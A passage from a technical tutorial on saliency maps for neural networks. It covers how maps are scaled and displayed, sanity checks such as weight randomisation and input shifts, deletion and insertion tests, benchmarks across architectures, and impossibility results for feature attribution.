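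To cover 75% of the total, a picture would have to include pixels with scores 25 times lower than the highest. Their brightness would be about 10, which looks black. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore clipped the scores at the 99th percentile. This reduced the ratio from 25 to 5 and raised the brightness of the weaker pixels to about 50, which is enough to see. But the top 1% of pixels all got the same brightness, so the picture no longer shows differences among them.

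Clipping at the lower end hides weak scores and makes a map look more focused. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* smooths each map, divides it by its 99th percentile, and applies a threshold, by default the 99th percentile for brain scans and the 95th for photographs. These thresholds gave the best agreement with the expected regions in nearly all cases. Tuning the threshold is a reasonable way to give every method a fair chance in a comparison, but it makes the agreement depend partly on the tuning.

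A percentile threshold also keeps a fixed share of the pixels, however weak their scores are. Even a map of pure noise would have a brightest 1%, and smoothing would turn those scattered pixels into blobs that look like meaningful regions.

### One scale for one map or for many

If each map is scaled by its own largest absolute score, the map of a weakly active unit can look as intense as that of a strongly active one. On the input (3, 1), the neuron h1 has an activation of 2 and contributions (3, −1). On (0.03, 0.01), its activation is 0.02 and its contributions are (0.03, −0.01). Dividing each pair by its largest absolute value gives (1, −0.33), so the two maps look identical even though one activation is 100 times the other. If both pairs are instead divided by a shared limit of 3, the second map becomes (0.01, −0.003) and is almost blank.

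*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) measured how misleading separate scaling can be. Its method combines a layer's channels into an activation map of where the network recognises a concept, such as stripes, but the scaling problem is the same. The method was tested on a network trained with photographs that carried small tags, using 200 test images with each tag and 200 without it.

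When they scaled each map by its own minimum and maximum, the average brightness on images without the tag was 0.44 for one tag and 0.27 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1. With shared limits, which they estimated from example images with the concept and from random images, the averages were 0.003 and 0.001. On images that did contain the tag, the two kinds of scaling located it about equally well, so someone who looked only at those images would not notice the problem.

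*Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (2024) shows the same effect with Grad-CAM. In its examples, maps drawn on a common scale faded as the network's confidence in the class fell, but maps scaled separately did not.

One way to set shared limits for a hidden unit comes from *Feature Accentuation* (2024). It collects the unit's scores over a whole set of images and finds two percentiles of them, P1 and P2. A score u then gets the displayed value

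v = (u − P1) / (P2 − P1),

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. For signed maps, one can instead divide by a high percentile of the absolute scores over the whole set and clip the results to the range from −1 to 1. Tětková and colleagues use the 99th percentile over their set because a single extreme score could otherwise make every other map look blank.

Shared limits make one unit's scores comparable across images if the method and baseline are the same, but not across methods, because different methods can produce scores of very different sizes. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* divides each map by its own 99th percentile, which makes it easier to compare the patterns from different methods but removes any information about strength.

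Even with a shared scale, the same feature can score differently in two images. *From slides (through tiles) to pixels* (2023), a paper on tissue images, found that the score of a feature visible in two overlapping sections depended on what else each section contained. In the worked network, the contribution of x1 = 3 to y also depends on the rest of the input. It is 3.75 on (3, 1) but −2.57 on (3, 4), where h1 is off.

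### Colours and overlays

A signed map needs a colour scale with its neutral colour at zero. If the scale for a map with scores 3.75 and −2.75 runs from the lowest score to the highest, its midpoint is 0.5, and a score of 0.3 would appear in the negative colour. The limits should be −3.75 and 3.75. Scaling the positive and negative scores separately also keeps the neutral colour at zero, but gives −2.75 the same intensity as 3.75.

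The colours have no fixed meaning. Tětková and colleagues use green for positive scores and red for negative ones, as do Sundararajan and colleagues, while many other papers use red for positive and blue for negative. Without a colour bar, a reader can therefore mistake positive scores for negative ones. Many people with colour blindness also have trouble telling red from green.

For maps without negative scores, a color scale that gets steadily brighter is easiest to read. A rainbow scale has bright bands in the middle that can look like boundaries even where the scores change gradually.

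An overlay shows which part of the photograph each score belongs to, but it can hide the photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues put the coloured map on a grey version of the photograph so that their colours don't mix. They also suggest letting the viewer switch the map on and off, or drawing only outlines around the important regions. A program makes these outlines by filling small holes in the map, removing stray dots, and tracing the connected regions with the highest total scores. If the network relies on a fine, scattered texture, this cleaning may remove the evidence for it.

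Another option is to use the scores as a mask that shows the photograph only where they are high, as Unofficial Google Data Science's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* (2017) does. However, a black pixel stays black even if it has the highest score.

For Grad-CAM, showing the squares of the grid without blurring them keeps its coarse resolution visible.

### How viewers respond

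Sundararajan and colleagues asked five ophthalmologists which display better supported their assessment of diabetic eye disease, with two of the five judging each image. On 87 images, the doctors preferred the unclipped map to a clipped one by about two to one. The unclipped map missed important features more often but highlighted less that the doctors considered irrelevant. In a second comparison, on 51 images, they preferred outlines to the clipped map by about the same ratio, although the outlines missed more features.

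These results concern preference, not the accuracy of the diagnoses. A developer may also need to see a feature that a doctor considers irrelevant. In one clipped map, the network appeared to use a notch in the image that was unrelated to the disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that certain cameras produced the notch and had photographed more cases of a particular kind.

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, ran a larger study in which 90 people saw Grad-CAM maps as yes-or-no masks, contour lines or heatmaps. For each photograph, participants saw nine versions of the same map with different display limits and selected those that captured the object well. Most of the maps matched the object only partly.

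Participants accepted an average of 3.6 of the nine versions when the map covered too much and 2.4 when it covered too little. As the overlap with the object improved, acceptance rose faster for heatmaps and contours than for masks, probably because viewers could disregard weakly highlighted areas. For heatmaps, the lower display limit, below which everything is dark, influenced the judgements most. Display limits alone can therefore determine whether a map seems to match an object, though the study did not test whether the maps were true to the network.

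There is little evidence on whether the way a map is displayed changes how well people perform a task. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies, found only two that varied the display. In one, radiologists diagnosed bone fractures more accurately with detailed maps than with coarse ones, but only the more experienced radiologists showed this effect. Radiologists were also more accurate with ordinary heatmaps than with maps that used red and blue for the presence or absence of a fracture, but only if they were less experienced. The other study found no difference between a heatmap and a display that used blurring.

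### What to report with a map

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend labelling a map with the class, its score and the sign of the contributions shown. Reproducing or comparing maps takes more information. For the worked network, a full description would be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network and input | Worked network, input (3, 1) |
| Target and its value | Logit y = 1 |
| Method and settings | Integrated gradients, four midpoint samples, completeness gap 0 |
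| Baseline | (0, 0), where y = 0 |
| Scaling | Divided by 3.75, no clipping |
| Sign | Kept, with white at zero, green for positive and red for negative |

For a hidden unit, the description should also name the layer and state whether the target is one position, a sum or a maximum. The activation means little without the unit's usual range, so it helps to add a reference value such as the unit's 99th percentile activation over a dataset. For an image, the description should include the rule for combining colour channels, any smoothing, the original grid size, and whether the display limits come from one map or a whole set. A colour bar in the original units lets readers estimate the scores from the picture, and publishing the array of scores lets them redraw the map with other settings.

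## Testing whether a map reflects the network

An edge detector marks the places in a picture where the brightness changes sharply. It uses no network or training data, but *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* shows with several photographs that its output can look strikingly like a saliency map. Someone who expects a network to recognise a bird by its outline will see the outline in both the edge detector's output and the saliency map, and may accept either as an explanation. They can just as easily reject a correct map, such as one that highlights the grass behind the bird when the network relies on the grass.

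How a map looks is therefore poor evidence of its faithfulness, the degree to which its scores match what the network uses. There is also rarely a correct map to compare it with. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) notes that producing one would require a full understanding of how the network reaches its output, which would make the map unnecessary. Researchers instead test whether a map behaves as a faithful one should. For example, it should change when the network loses what it has learned, and removing the highest-scoring parts of the input should change the target more than removing other parts.

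### Replacing trained weights with random ones

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reported in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* that networks with random weights produced maps similar to those of trained networks. A method that produces similar maps for both can't be showing what the trained network learned. The group expanded the work in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which describes two tests.

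The first test replaces the weights of the output layer with random numbers, makes a new map of the same image, and compares it with the original. It then randomises the next layer down as well, and so on to the input, which took 17 steps on Inception v3. A variant randomises only one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged.

The second test uses a new network, trained on images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of the labels. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

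| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map breaks into separate pieces |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit keeps positive scores |

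The group concluded that gradients and Grad-CAM pass and that guided backpropagation fails. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, also fails.

Part of the explanation is that even an untrained convolutional network responds to edges. In a network that slides one random 3-by-3 filter over a greyscale image, applies ReLU and adds up the results, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby filter positions are active. In a uniform area they are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant there and changes only near edges. Methods that multiply by the input have a further problem, because the product of an image and random numbers still looks like the image, particularly if most of the image is black.

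The result also depends on how the two maps are compared. For integrated gradients on Inception v3, the rank correlation between the original and the new map fell to zero almost at once when the values kept their signs, but stayed high when only absolute values were compared. The worked network shows how this can happen. On the input (3, 1), the gradient of y is (1, −3). If randomizing the output weights changes them from 2, −1 and 4 to −1, 2 and 1, the gradient becomes (1, 3). The absolute values are the same, but increasing x2 now raises the logit instead of lowering it.

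Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, had raised this objection to the group's first paper. Their second objection was that shared zeros inflate the correlation. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline, integrated gradients gives all of them a score of zero for any network. Two unrelated lists of positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half of their entries are zero in the same places.

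When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation of the absolute values dropped to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized. Two maps made by multiplying the same image by different random numbers have the same correlation, so what remained did not reflect the trained network. The later paper responded to the criticism by reporting correlations both with and without signs. It concluded that the scores from integrated gradients do depend on the weights, but that a person looking at an unsigned picture could easily miss this.

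Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the table suggests. One of the measures, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two pictures patch by patch. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 changed about as little as guided backpropagation's.

### What a pass or a failure means

A map can pass the randomisation test without being informative. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show this from the formula for SSIM, which contains the factor

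(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If a method outputs pure noise, the covariance is zero on average and the factor is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. Plain gradients resemble noise in deep ReLU networks, so some of their success in this test may come from the noise alone.

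A correct map should not always change completely when a network's weights are randomised. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of VGG-16, up to layer 12, and randomised everything above them. LRP maps of the correct class still showed faces, hats and the outline of a fish, while a lake and a lawn had low scores both before and after. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, the layers above cannot respond to it either, whatever their weights, so a faithful map must give that pixel a score near zero in both networks.

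Strong activations also tend to stay influential when weights are randomised. Suppose half of a neuron's inputs are three times as large as the other half, and random weights give the larger half a positive total. By the paper's formula, the smaller half matches or exceeds that total in only about 10% of draws. In ResNet-34, strong activations also persist because each block adds its original input to the output of its weighted layers. Randomising one layer in the last block left the logits largely unchanged, and an accurate map should reflect that.

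Binder and colleagues became interested in these problems because two kinds of test gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly on tests that randomise the weights. But when the group replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies, these methods found regions that mattered more to the prediction than those found by gradients or integrated gradients. Several of the group helped to develop LRP, though the argument about noise holds for any method. The group recommends using randomisation only to check whether a map depends on the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

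A failure can also come from the choice of images. In MNIST, the digit is the only object in the image, so a trained and an untrained network may both give maps of the digit, and the trained network's map may still be correct. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one task, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. In another task, a network saw two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and had to name the one that belonged to a fixed group of classes.

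Guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks. Its maps highlighted the object that determined the label, while the maps for random networks covered both objects, so the maps depend at least partly on the weights. But Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye from examples, and the result is compatible with the earlier finding that guided maps hardly differ between classes. A network that has learned not to use the baboon may have few active filters left on it, so its guided maps would leave the baboon out for every class.

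*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents a variant of gradient times input whose map for VGG-19 turns almost blank when any layer is randomized. The method clearly passes the test, but this is not evidence that its scores for the trained network are right.

For a hidden unit, the randomisation has to start at the unit and work down. In the worked network, the output weights have no effect on h1, so changing them should not change its map. Replacing the weights into h1, (1, −1), with (−0.5, 2) should change the map, and the gradient does change to (−0.5, 2). Random weights can also switch the unit off, which makes its gradient map blank and can be mistaken for passing the test, so the sum before ReLU is the better target here. For an SAE latent, the autoencoder's weights are randomised first, then the network's layers below it. The label test does not work for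 hidden units, because a network trained from scratch on other labels has no unit that corresponds to the original one.

### Shifting the input

Kindermans and colleagues test the reverse case, a change that should not affect the map. They add the same constant m to every input and cancel its effect in the first layer by changing each neuron's bias from b to b − w · m, where w is the neuron's weights. The resulting second network has the same weights as the first and gives the same output for each shifted picture as the first gives for the original. In their experiment, one network received MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other received the same digits with values from −1 to 0.

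In the worked network, adding 1 to both inputs turns (3, 1) into (4, 2). The bias of h2 falls from −1 to −3 and that of h3 from −2 to −3, while that of h1 stays at 0, and y is still 1.

| Method | Original network, (3, 1) | Shifted network, (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −3) | (1, −3) |
| Gradient times input | (3, −3) | (4, −6) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) in both | (3.75, −2.75) | (6, −5) |
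| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted to (1, 1) | (3.75, −2.75) | (3.75, −2.75) |

On MNIST, gradients and guided backpropagation likewise gave identical maps for both networks, while gradient times input and LRP did not. Integrated gradients failed with a baseline of zeros but passed with a black image as the baseline, because black moved from 0 to −1 together with the pixels. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method whose maps it averaged.

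Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the inputs by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant. This time integrated gradients failed with the black image too, and the checkerboard appeared in the map. Someone who wanted to manipulate a map could choose a shift that makes gradient times input display almost any picture.

These failures come more from the choice of baseline than from integrated gradients. In the shifted network, (0, 0) stands for what used to be (−1, −1), so the two maps have different starting points. The change in y happens to be 1 from both, but the maps divide it differently. Shifting the baseline along with the input always restores the original map, even with a checkerboard. Gradient times input has no baseline to adjust, so its failure is more serious. This matters in practice because preprocessing often subtracts the average colour. A baseline of zeros is then a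 plain image of that colour, and someone who thinks it is black will misread the map.

The test works unchanged for hidden units. The correction happens in the first layer, so every activation above it is the same in both networks.

### Deletion and insertion

Neither test so far checks whether the highest-scoring parts matter most. Deletion does this by removing the parts of the input from the highest score to the lowest and reading the target after each step. Insertion starts from an empty input and adds the parts back in the same order. Schinagl and colleagues write the two scores as averages over all N steps:

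deletion = (1/N) · Σ_k f(x without its k highest-scoring parts)

insertion = (1/N) · Σ_k f(only the k highest-scoring parts of x)

A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. With 0 for a missing value, the worked network has only two possible orders:

| Order | y during deletion | Deletion score | y during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, then x2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 4, 1 | 2.5 |
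| x2, then x1 | 4, 0 | 2 | 0, 1 | 0.5 |

Ranking x1 first gives better results on both deletion and insertion. The unsigned gradient map, (1, 3), ranks x2 first and so does worse. Integrated gradients, (3.75, −2.75), and RISE, (2.5, 0.5), both rank x1 first, and they get the same result because these tests measure only the order of the parts. The tests therefore miss a difference between the two maps, which is that only integrated gradients shows that x2 lowers y.

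Schinagl and colleagues train their map generator on smooth versions of these two scores, so it will naturally do well on both. Its results on other tests are more informative.

A more basic problem, which also affects black-box maps, is that removing parts of an image produces images unlike any the network was trained on. Li and colleagues warn that the output can then change enormously even when the removed pixels have little relevance.

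The two scores can also rank maps differently. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) tested maps for networks that label every pixel of an image. Broad maps tended to score better on insertion, which ranked the methods differently from deletion. The method that did best on deletion scores regions by covering them and recording the drop in the target. This is nearly what the deletion test does, which partly explains the method's lead. It was also the least stable method when the image changed slightly, while a purely gradient-based method was the most stable.

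The target in that study was the average probability of a class within a region, so deletion does not require a logit. For a hidden unit, one measures the activation at each step and divides it by the activation on the full image, because units have no common scale. On (3, 1), h1 starts at 2. Removing x1 first gives 0 and 0, for a score of 0. Removing x2 first gives 3 and 0, which average 1.5, for a score of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Han and colleagues ran the insertion version on SAE latents. An inactive unit's activation is already 0 and cannot fall, so the test has to use the sum before ReLU instead, without the division. It also helps to measure the unit on the fully covered image, because if the unit responds to dark areas and the filling is black, the curve ends high whatever the map looks like.

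### How the filling decides the result

In September 2026, Poolpol and colleagues measured how much deletion scores depend on what replaces the removed patches. Using the breast MRI transformer described earlier, which sorts scans into three classes, they compared four ways of removing a patch. Two replaced it with a black or a white value outside the range of the test scans. A third used the lowest intensity in the same scan. The fourth, attention masking, used no replacement value and blocked the patch in the attention computation so that no other patch could take information from it.

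| Order of removal | Black | Scan's lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |

(Gradient attention rollout is attention rollout with the attention weights adjusted by gradients. Lower scores are better.)

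With black filling, Grad-CAM barely beat a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, both did far better than random. The maps were the same in every column, so the differences between columns came from the test.

The random row suggests why. With black filling, even random removal scored 0.355, close to the 0.333 that a network would average over three classes if its output no longer depended on the scan. A few black patches anywhere must therefore have been enough to ruin the prediction, after which it made no difference which patches were removed next. With attention masking, confidence fell slowly under random removal, so a good map could do better than random removal.

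Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled of the four. It separates the saliency methods best, but that does not prove that the resulting order is right, and the network was not trained on scans with missing patches either. Attention masking also cannot be used on convolutional networks. With every filling, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout beat the other methods in the comparison. Which of the two came first varied, and the differences between them were small compared with the uncertainty from 116 scans.

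Faithfulness correlation, a related measure, can fail altogether. It hides a random set of pixels, records the drop in the output, and repeats this many times, then computes the correlation between the drops and the total scores of the hidden pixels. Nishankar and colleagues calculated it for 13 methods on eight networks, hiding 224 pixels at a time (less than 0.5% of the image) in 20 runs per image. All the averages lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and a statistical test found no consistent difference between the methods. Results for single images had a standard deviation of about 0.23, which is what correlations computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers would have. The software they used hides 224 pixels by default, so anyone who runs the measure without changing that setting may be measuring noise.

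### Retraining after removal

ROAR (remove and retrain), by Sara Hooker and colleagues, deals with the strange images by training a network on them. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes the procedure as removing the top t% of pixels from the training images, ranked by their saliency maps, and training new classifiers on the result. If the maps rank the important pixels highest, accuracy should drop steeply as t grows. The two mask-generating methods in that paper passed this test. According to Poolpol and colleagues, Hooker's group found that several other methods performed close to a random ranking.

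The maps explain the original network, but ROAR measures the accuracy of a new one. Suppose that every car in the dataset shows a wheel and a number plate, and that the original network uses only the wheel. A faithful map marks the wheel, but when the wheel is removed, the new network learns to use the number plate and stays accurate, so the map fails the test. ROAR measures how much information about the label the removed pixels held, and the original network may have used only some of it. If the maps trace the outline of each object, the new network can also learn to recognize the object from the shape of the holes.

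Cost is another obstacle. Comparing ten methods at five values of t takes 50 training runs, plus five for a random order.

ROAR can't be applied directly to a hidden unit, because a newly trained network has no matching unit. Instead, one could record the unit's activation on the original images and train a new network to predict it from images without the highest-scoring pixels. If the predictions remain accurate, the removed pixels held little information about the activation that the rest of the image lacked. As before, this doesn't show that the unit ignores the removed pixels, because the remaining pixels may be correlated with the evidence it uses.

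### Building images with a known answer

Another approach is to construct a task in which only certain pixels can be useful. Yona and Greenfeld do this with their digit-and-shape images. Li and colleagues use BAM, a dataset that Yang and Kim made by pasting objects such as dogs into photographs of scenes such as kitchens. One network learns to name the object and another learns to name the scene. The average score on the object's pixels should be much higher for the first network than for the second. The pictures are the same for both networks, so an edge detector would show no difference.

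FunnyBirds, by Robin Hesse and colleagues, is a dataset of computer-generated birds designed for experiments that change the image (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023, *Saliency-Bench*). The software assembles each bird from parts, so it can draw the same bird again without its beak. The new picture has no grey patch where the beak was, and it is an ordinary input as long as the training images also included incomplete birds. The change in the logit is then a good measure of how much the beak mattered, and one can compare it with the map's total score for the beak.

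The known answer is correct only if the network solved the task in the intended way. On Yona and Greenfeld's side-by-side photographs, the network reached only 77% accuracy, so it may not have fully learned which picture to ignore. A method that works on cartoon birds may do worse on photographs, where the evidence is less neatly divided into parts.

Redrawn images work well for testing maps of hidden units because the test requires no assumption about what the unit ought to detect. One records the unit's activation with and without each part of the image and compares the changes with the map. A map for a single neuron in a convolutional network can also be checked without extra work, because the true score of every pixel outside the neuron's receptive field is zero. A plain gradient map always passes this check, but Grad-CAM can fail it, as it did for the single neuron described earlier.

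### Why the object is not the answer

Since most photographs have no known answer, many studies use the location of the object instead. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value lies inside a box around the object. The August 2026 benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues reports this alongside the share of the total score within the object's exact outline:

| Network | Grad-CAM: peak in box | Grad-CAM: score in outline | VarGrad: peak in box | VarGrad: score in outline |
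|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 98% | 58% | 98% | 58% |
| ViT-B/16 (standard transformer) | 93% | 56% | 76% | 40% |
| Swin-B (attention within windows) | 100% | 51% | 71% | 39% |
| PVT-v2-B2 (reduced attention) | 84% | 43% | 88% | 53% |
| MaxViT-S (local and grid attention) | 100% | 60% | 68% | 44% |
| MobileViT-v2 (part convolutional) | 100% | 55% | 90% | 55% |
| EfficientViT-B1 (linear attention) | 70% | 39% | 90% | 54% |
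| EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) | 55% | 27% | 92% | 57% |
| Random map | 61% | 18% | 61% | 18% |

The outline is a better guide than the boxes because the boxes are so large. VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on the outline measure in five of the eight networks. Nishankar and colleagues computed this measure for only six methods, all based on gradients or class activation maps, and none placed more than 60% of its score on the object.

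The other 40% are not necessarily errors, since the network may use the background. For the class "safe", part of the evidence was a watermark, so a map that marked the watermark would be correct but would still lose the pointing game. A method that always put its peak in the middle of the picture would do well without using the network. Li and colleagues add that a good map need not cover the whole object, because a few distinctive regions may have determined the prediction.

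*Saliency-Bench* measures faithfulness separately from agreement with human annotation, which it calls "alignment". For its pictures of cats and dogs, the annotation is the animal's outline. A network that recognised a breed partly by the sofa it usually sits on should score badly on alignment, even if its saliency map is faithful. The low score would be a useful finding about the network and should not be blamed on the saliency method.

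Location is even less suitable for testing maps of hidden units. Zeiler and Fergus found a channel that responded to grass, and its maps would fail any test based on the main object. A proper test would need outlines of whatever the unit detects, but people usually learn what it detects by looking at its maps, which makes the test circular. Location tests are still useful when a method scores well below chance. If Grad-CAM's peak lands on the object less often than a random point does, as on EfficientViT-B2, and other methods find the object in the same network, the problem is most likely Grad-CAM.

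### How far results carry over to another network

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by their pointing game scores on each network and compared the rankings. The correlation between two networks' rankings averaged 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The correlation was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2.

Some of this disagreement is minor, because eight of the eleven applicable methods scored 92% or more on ResNet-50, and the order among near-equal scores is partly chance. But some reversals were large. Grad-CAM++, a version of Grad-CAM that weights each position by a ratio of higher derivatives, fell from 97% on ResNet-50 to 49% on ViT-B/16. The ratio's denominator can come close to zero when attention connects all the patches. On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ produced no usable map for 78 of 100 images.

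These differences may not be due to architecture alone, because the networks also differ in size. The software implementation also affects the results. Grad-CAM's instability on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the main results but 0.27 in a rerun with another implementation (lower is more stable). This gap is larger than many of the published differences between methods.

Different tests can also rank the same method differently. Guided backpropagation did well when Binder and colleagues covered regions of the input, but badly when they randomised the network's weights. Li and colleagues found no method that was best on every measure, although Grad-CAM and RISE did fairly well on most. It is therefore reasonable to use published rankings to draw up a shortlist, but they can't replace a test on the network and unit in question.

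### A procedure for one's own network

1. Decide whether the map should show sensitivity or contribution, and pick two or three methods that measure it. They should work in different ways, such as integrated gradients and occlusion, and suit the network's layers. Grad-CAM, for example, is a poor candidate for linear attention.
2. Choose the test images before looking at any maps. For a hidden unit, include images on which it is strongly active, weakly active and inactive. A hundred images is a sensible minimum, since small samples leave close results undecided.
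3. Run the cheap checks. These are the completeness gap for methods that should be complete, zero scores outside the receptive field of a single convolutional neuron, and an input shift to confirm what the baseline stands for.
4. Randomise the weights from the target downwards and compare signed scores, leaving out pixels that are zero by construction. Drop any method whose map stays the same, but don't rank the others by how much theirs changed.
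5. Run deletion and insertion with at least two fillings, or with attention masking in a transformer. Include a random order, an edge detector and a blob in the centre of the image as controls. A method that can't beat all three with both fillings has not shown that it reflects the network.
6. Create a few images with a known answer, for instance by pasting in a pattern that is known to drive the unit and checking that the activation rises. The pasted region should then score high, and a pasted pattern that leaves the activation unchanged should not.
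7. If the remaining methods disagree about a region, cover that region in several ways and read the target directly.

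## What can be concluded from a map

A saliency map shows which parts of an input matter to a target, but not what the network detects in them. Location alone can expose some faults. If a classifier has learned to recognise wolves by the snow they stand on, a map that is bright on the snow and dark on the wolf reveals this. But if a map is bright on a fox's ears, the network may be using their shape or their colour, and either would produce the same map.

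Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested how much maps help people in such cases. They recruited 1,150 people online to learn to predict a classifier's answers. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some also saw saliency maps while studying, but nobody saw maps while predicting, because a map might give the answer away. A control group saw maps that marked visually conspicuous areas and did not depend on the classifier.

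There were three tasks. One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the husky and fox tasks, the classifier was wrong on half of the images, so knowing the animals did not help. The table gives the participants' accuracy relative to people who studied without maps:

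| Map shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous areas (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the last husky session, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of the answers correctly, and people without maps predicted 63%. No method helped in the fox task. Colin and colleagues suspect that the highlighted regions of the two foxes look so alike that knowing where to look isn't enough. Across their tasks, maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes were more similar, but with only three tasks, other differences between the tasks could also explain this. Scores from deletion tests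 did not predict which maps would help.

Edited images can separate the effect of colour from that of shape, which a map cannot do. One can recolour the fox's ears without changing their outline, then reshape them without changing their colour, and measure the target each time.

### What a contribution leaves open

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive score from a complete and linear method, such as integrated gradients or Shapley values, does not reliably mean that raising an input part would raise the target. Nor does a score of zero reliably mean that the target does not depend on that part, though people often read scores in both these ways. If the class of possible networks is rich enough, these methods can do no better than guessing at how the target behaves when a part changes.

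A function f of a single input x shows why. If x is 3 and the baseline is 0, completeness requires the score of x to be f(3) − f(0), however f behaves near 3.

| Function f(x) | f(0) | f(3) | Score of x | f(3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| x − ReLU(x − 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x − 2·ReLU(x − 2.5) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(1 − x) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.1 |

The top three functions all have a score of 2, but raising x slightly makes one rise, leaves one unchanged and makes one fall. When x is near 3, the bottom function behaves exactly like the top one, but its score is 0. Replacing the bottom function's factor of 2 with another number c changes its score to 2 − c, so any score is possible.

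The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The method is complete. It is also linear in the sense that, if the target is a sum of functions of one part each, a part's score depends only on its own function, value and baseline.
- The part can vary over an interval around its present value, and at least some of the baseline values lie outside the interval in question. In the example, the interval could run from 2.6 to 3.4.
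- The class of possible networks includes functions that behave in either of the ways under comparison inside the interval and bend freely outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.
- The user has only the scores to go on.

Suppose a rule uses the scores to decide whether the target rises or falls as a part increases. Let p be the rule's worst-case probability of recognising a rising function in the class, and let q be the same for falling functions. The theorem is that p + q ≤ 1. A coin flip reaches this bound, with p = q = 0.5. The proof uses the same idea as the table. Any score can come from either a rising or a falling function, so the rule must treat the two alike.

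A worst case does not show how often maps mislead in practice, because training might never produce these awkward functions. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied averages over simple families of curves, such as f(x) = ax² − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the input is 1 and the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the score and the slope have opposite signs for about 31% of these curves.

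They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of small images. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, were close to guessing almost everywhere. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but were also close to guessing on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas people usually read a map by region. The theorem extends to groups of features, but the experiments did not test groups.

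### Narrower questions

The plain gradient is not complete and uses no baseline, so the theorem does not cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the gradient reliably shows whether the target responds to a change if the change is small enough, and how small depends on the network. In the worked network, the gradient for x2 at (3, 1.9) is −3, but raising x2 to 3 switches on h3 and increases y from −1.7 to −1.

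For larger changes, they recommend defining the question precisely and running the network to answer it. Running each function in the table above once more, at 3.1, shows whether it rises, falls or stays flat there.

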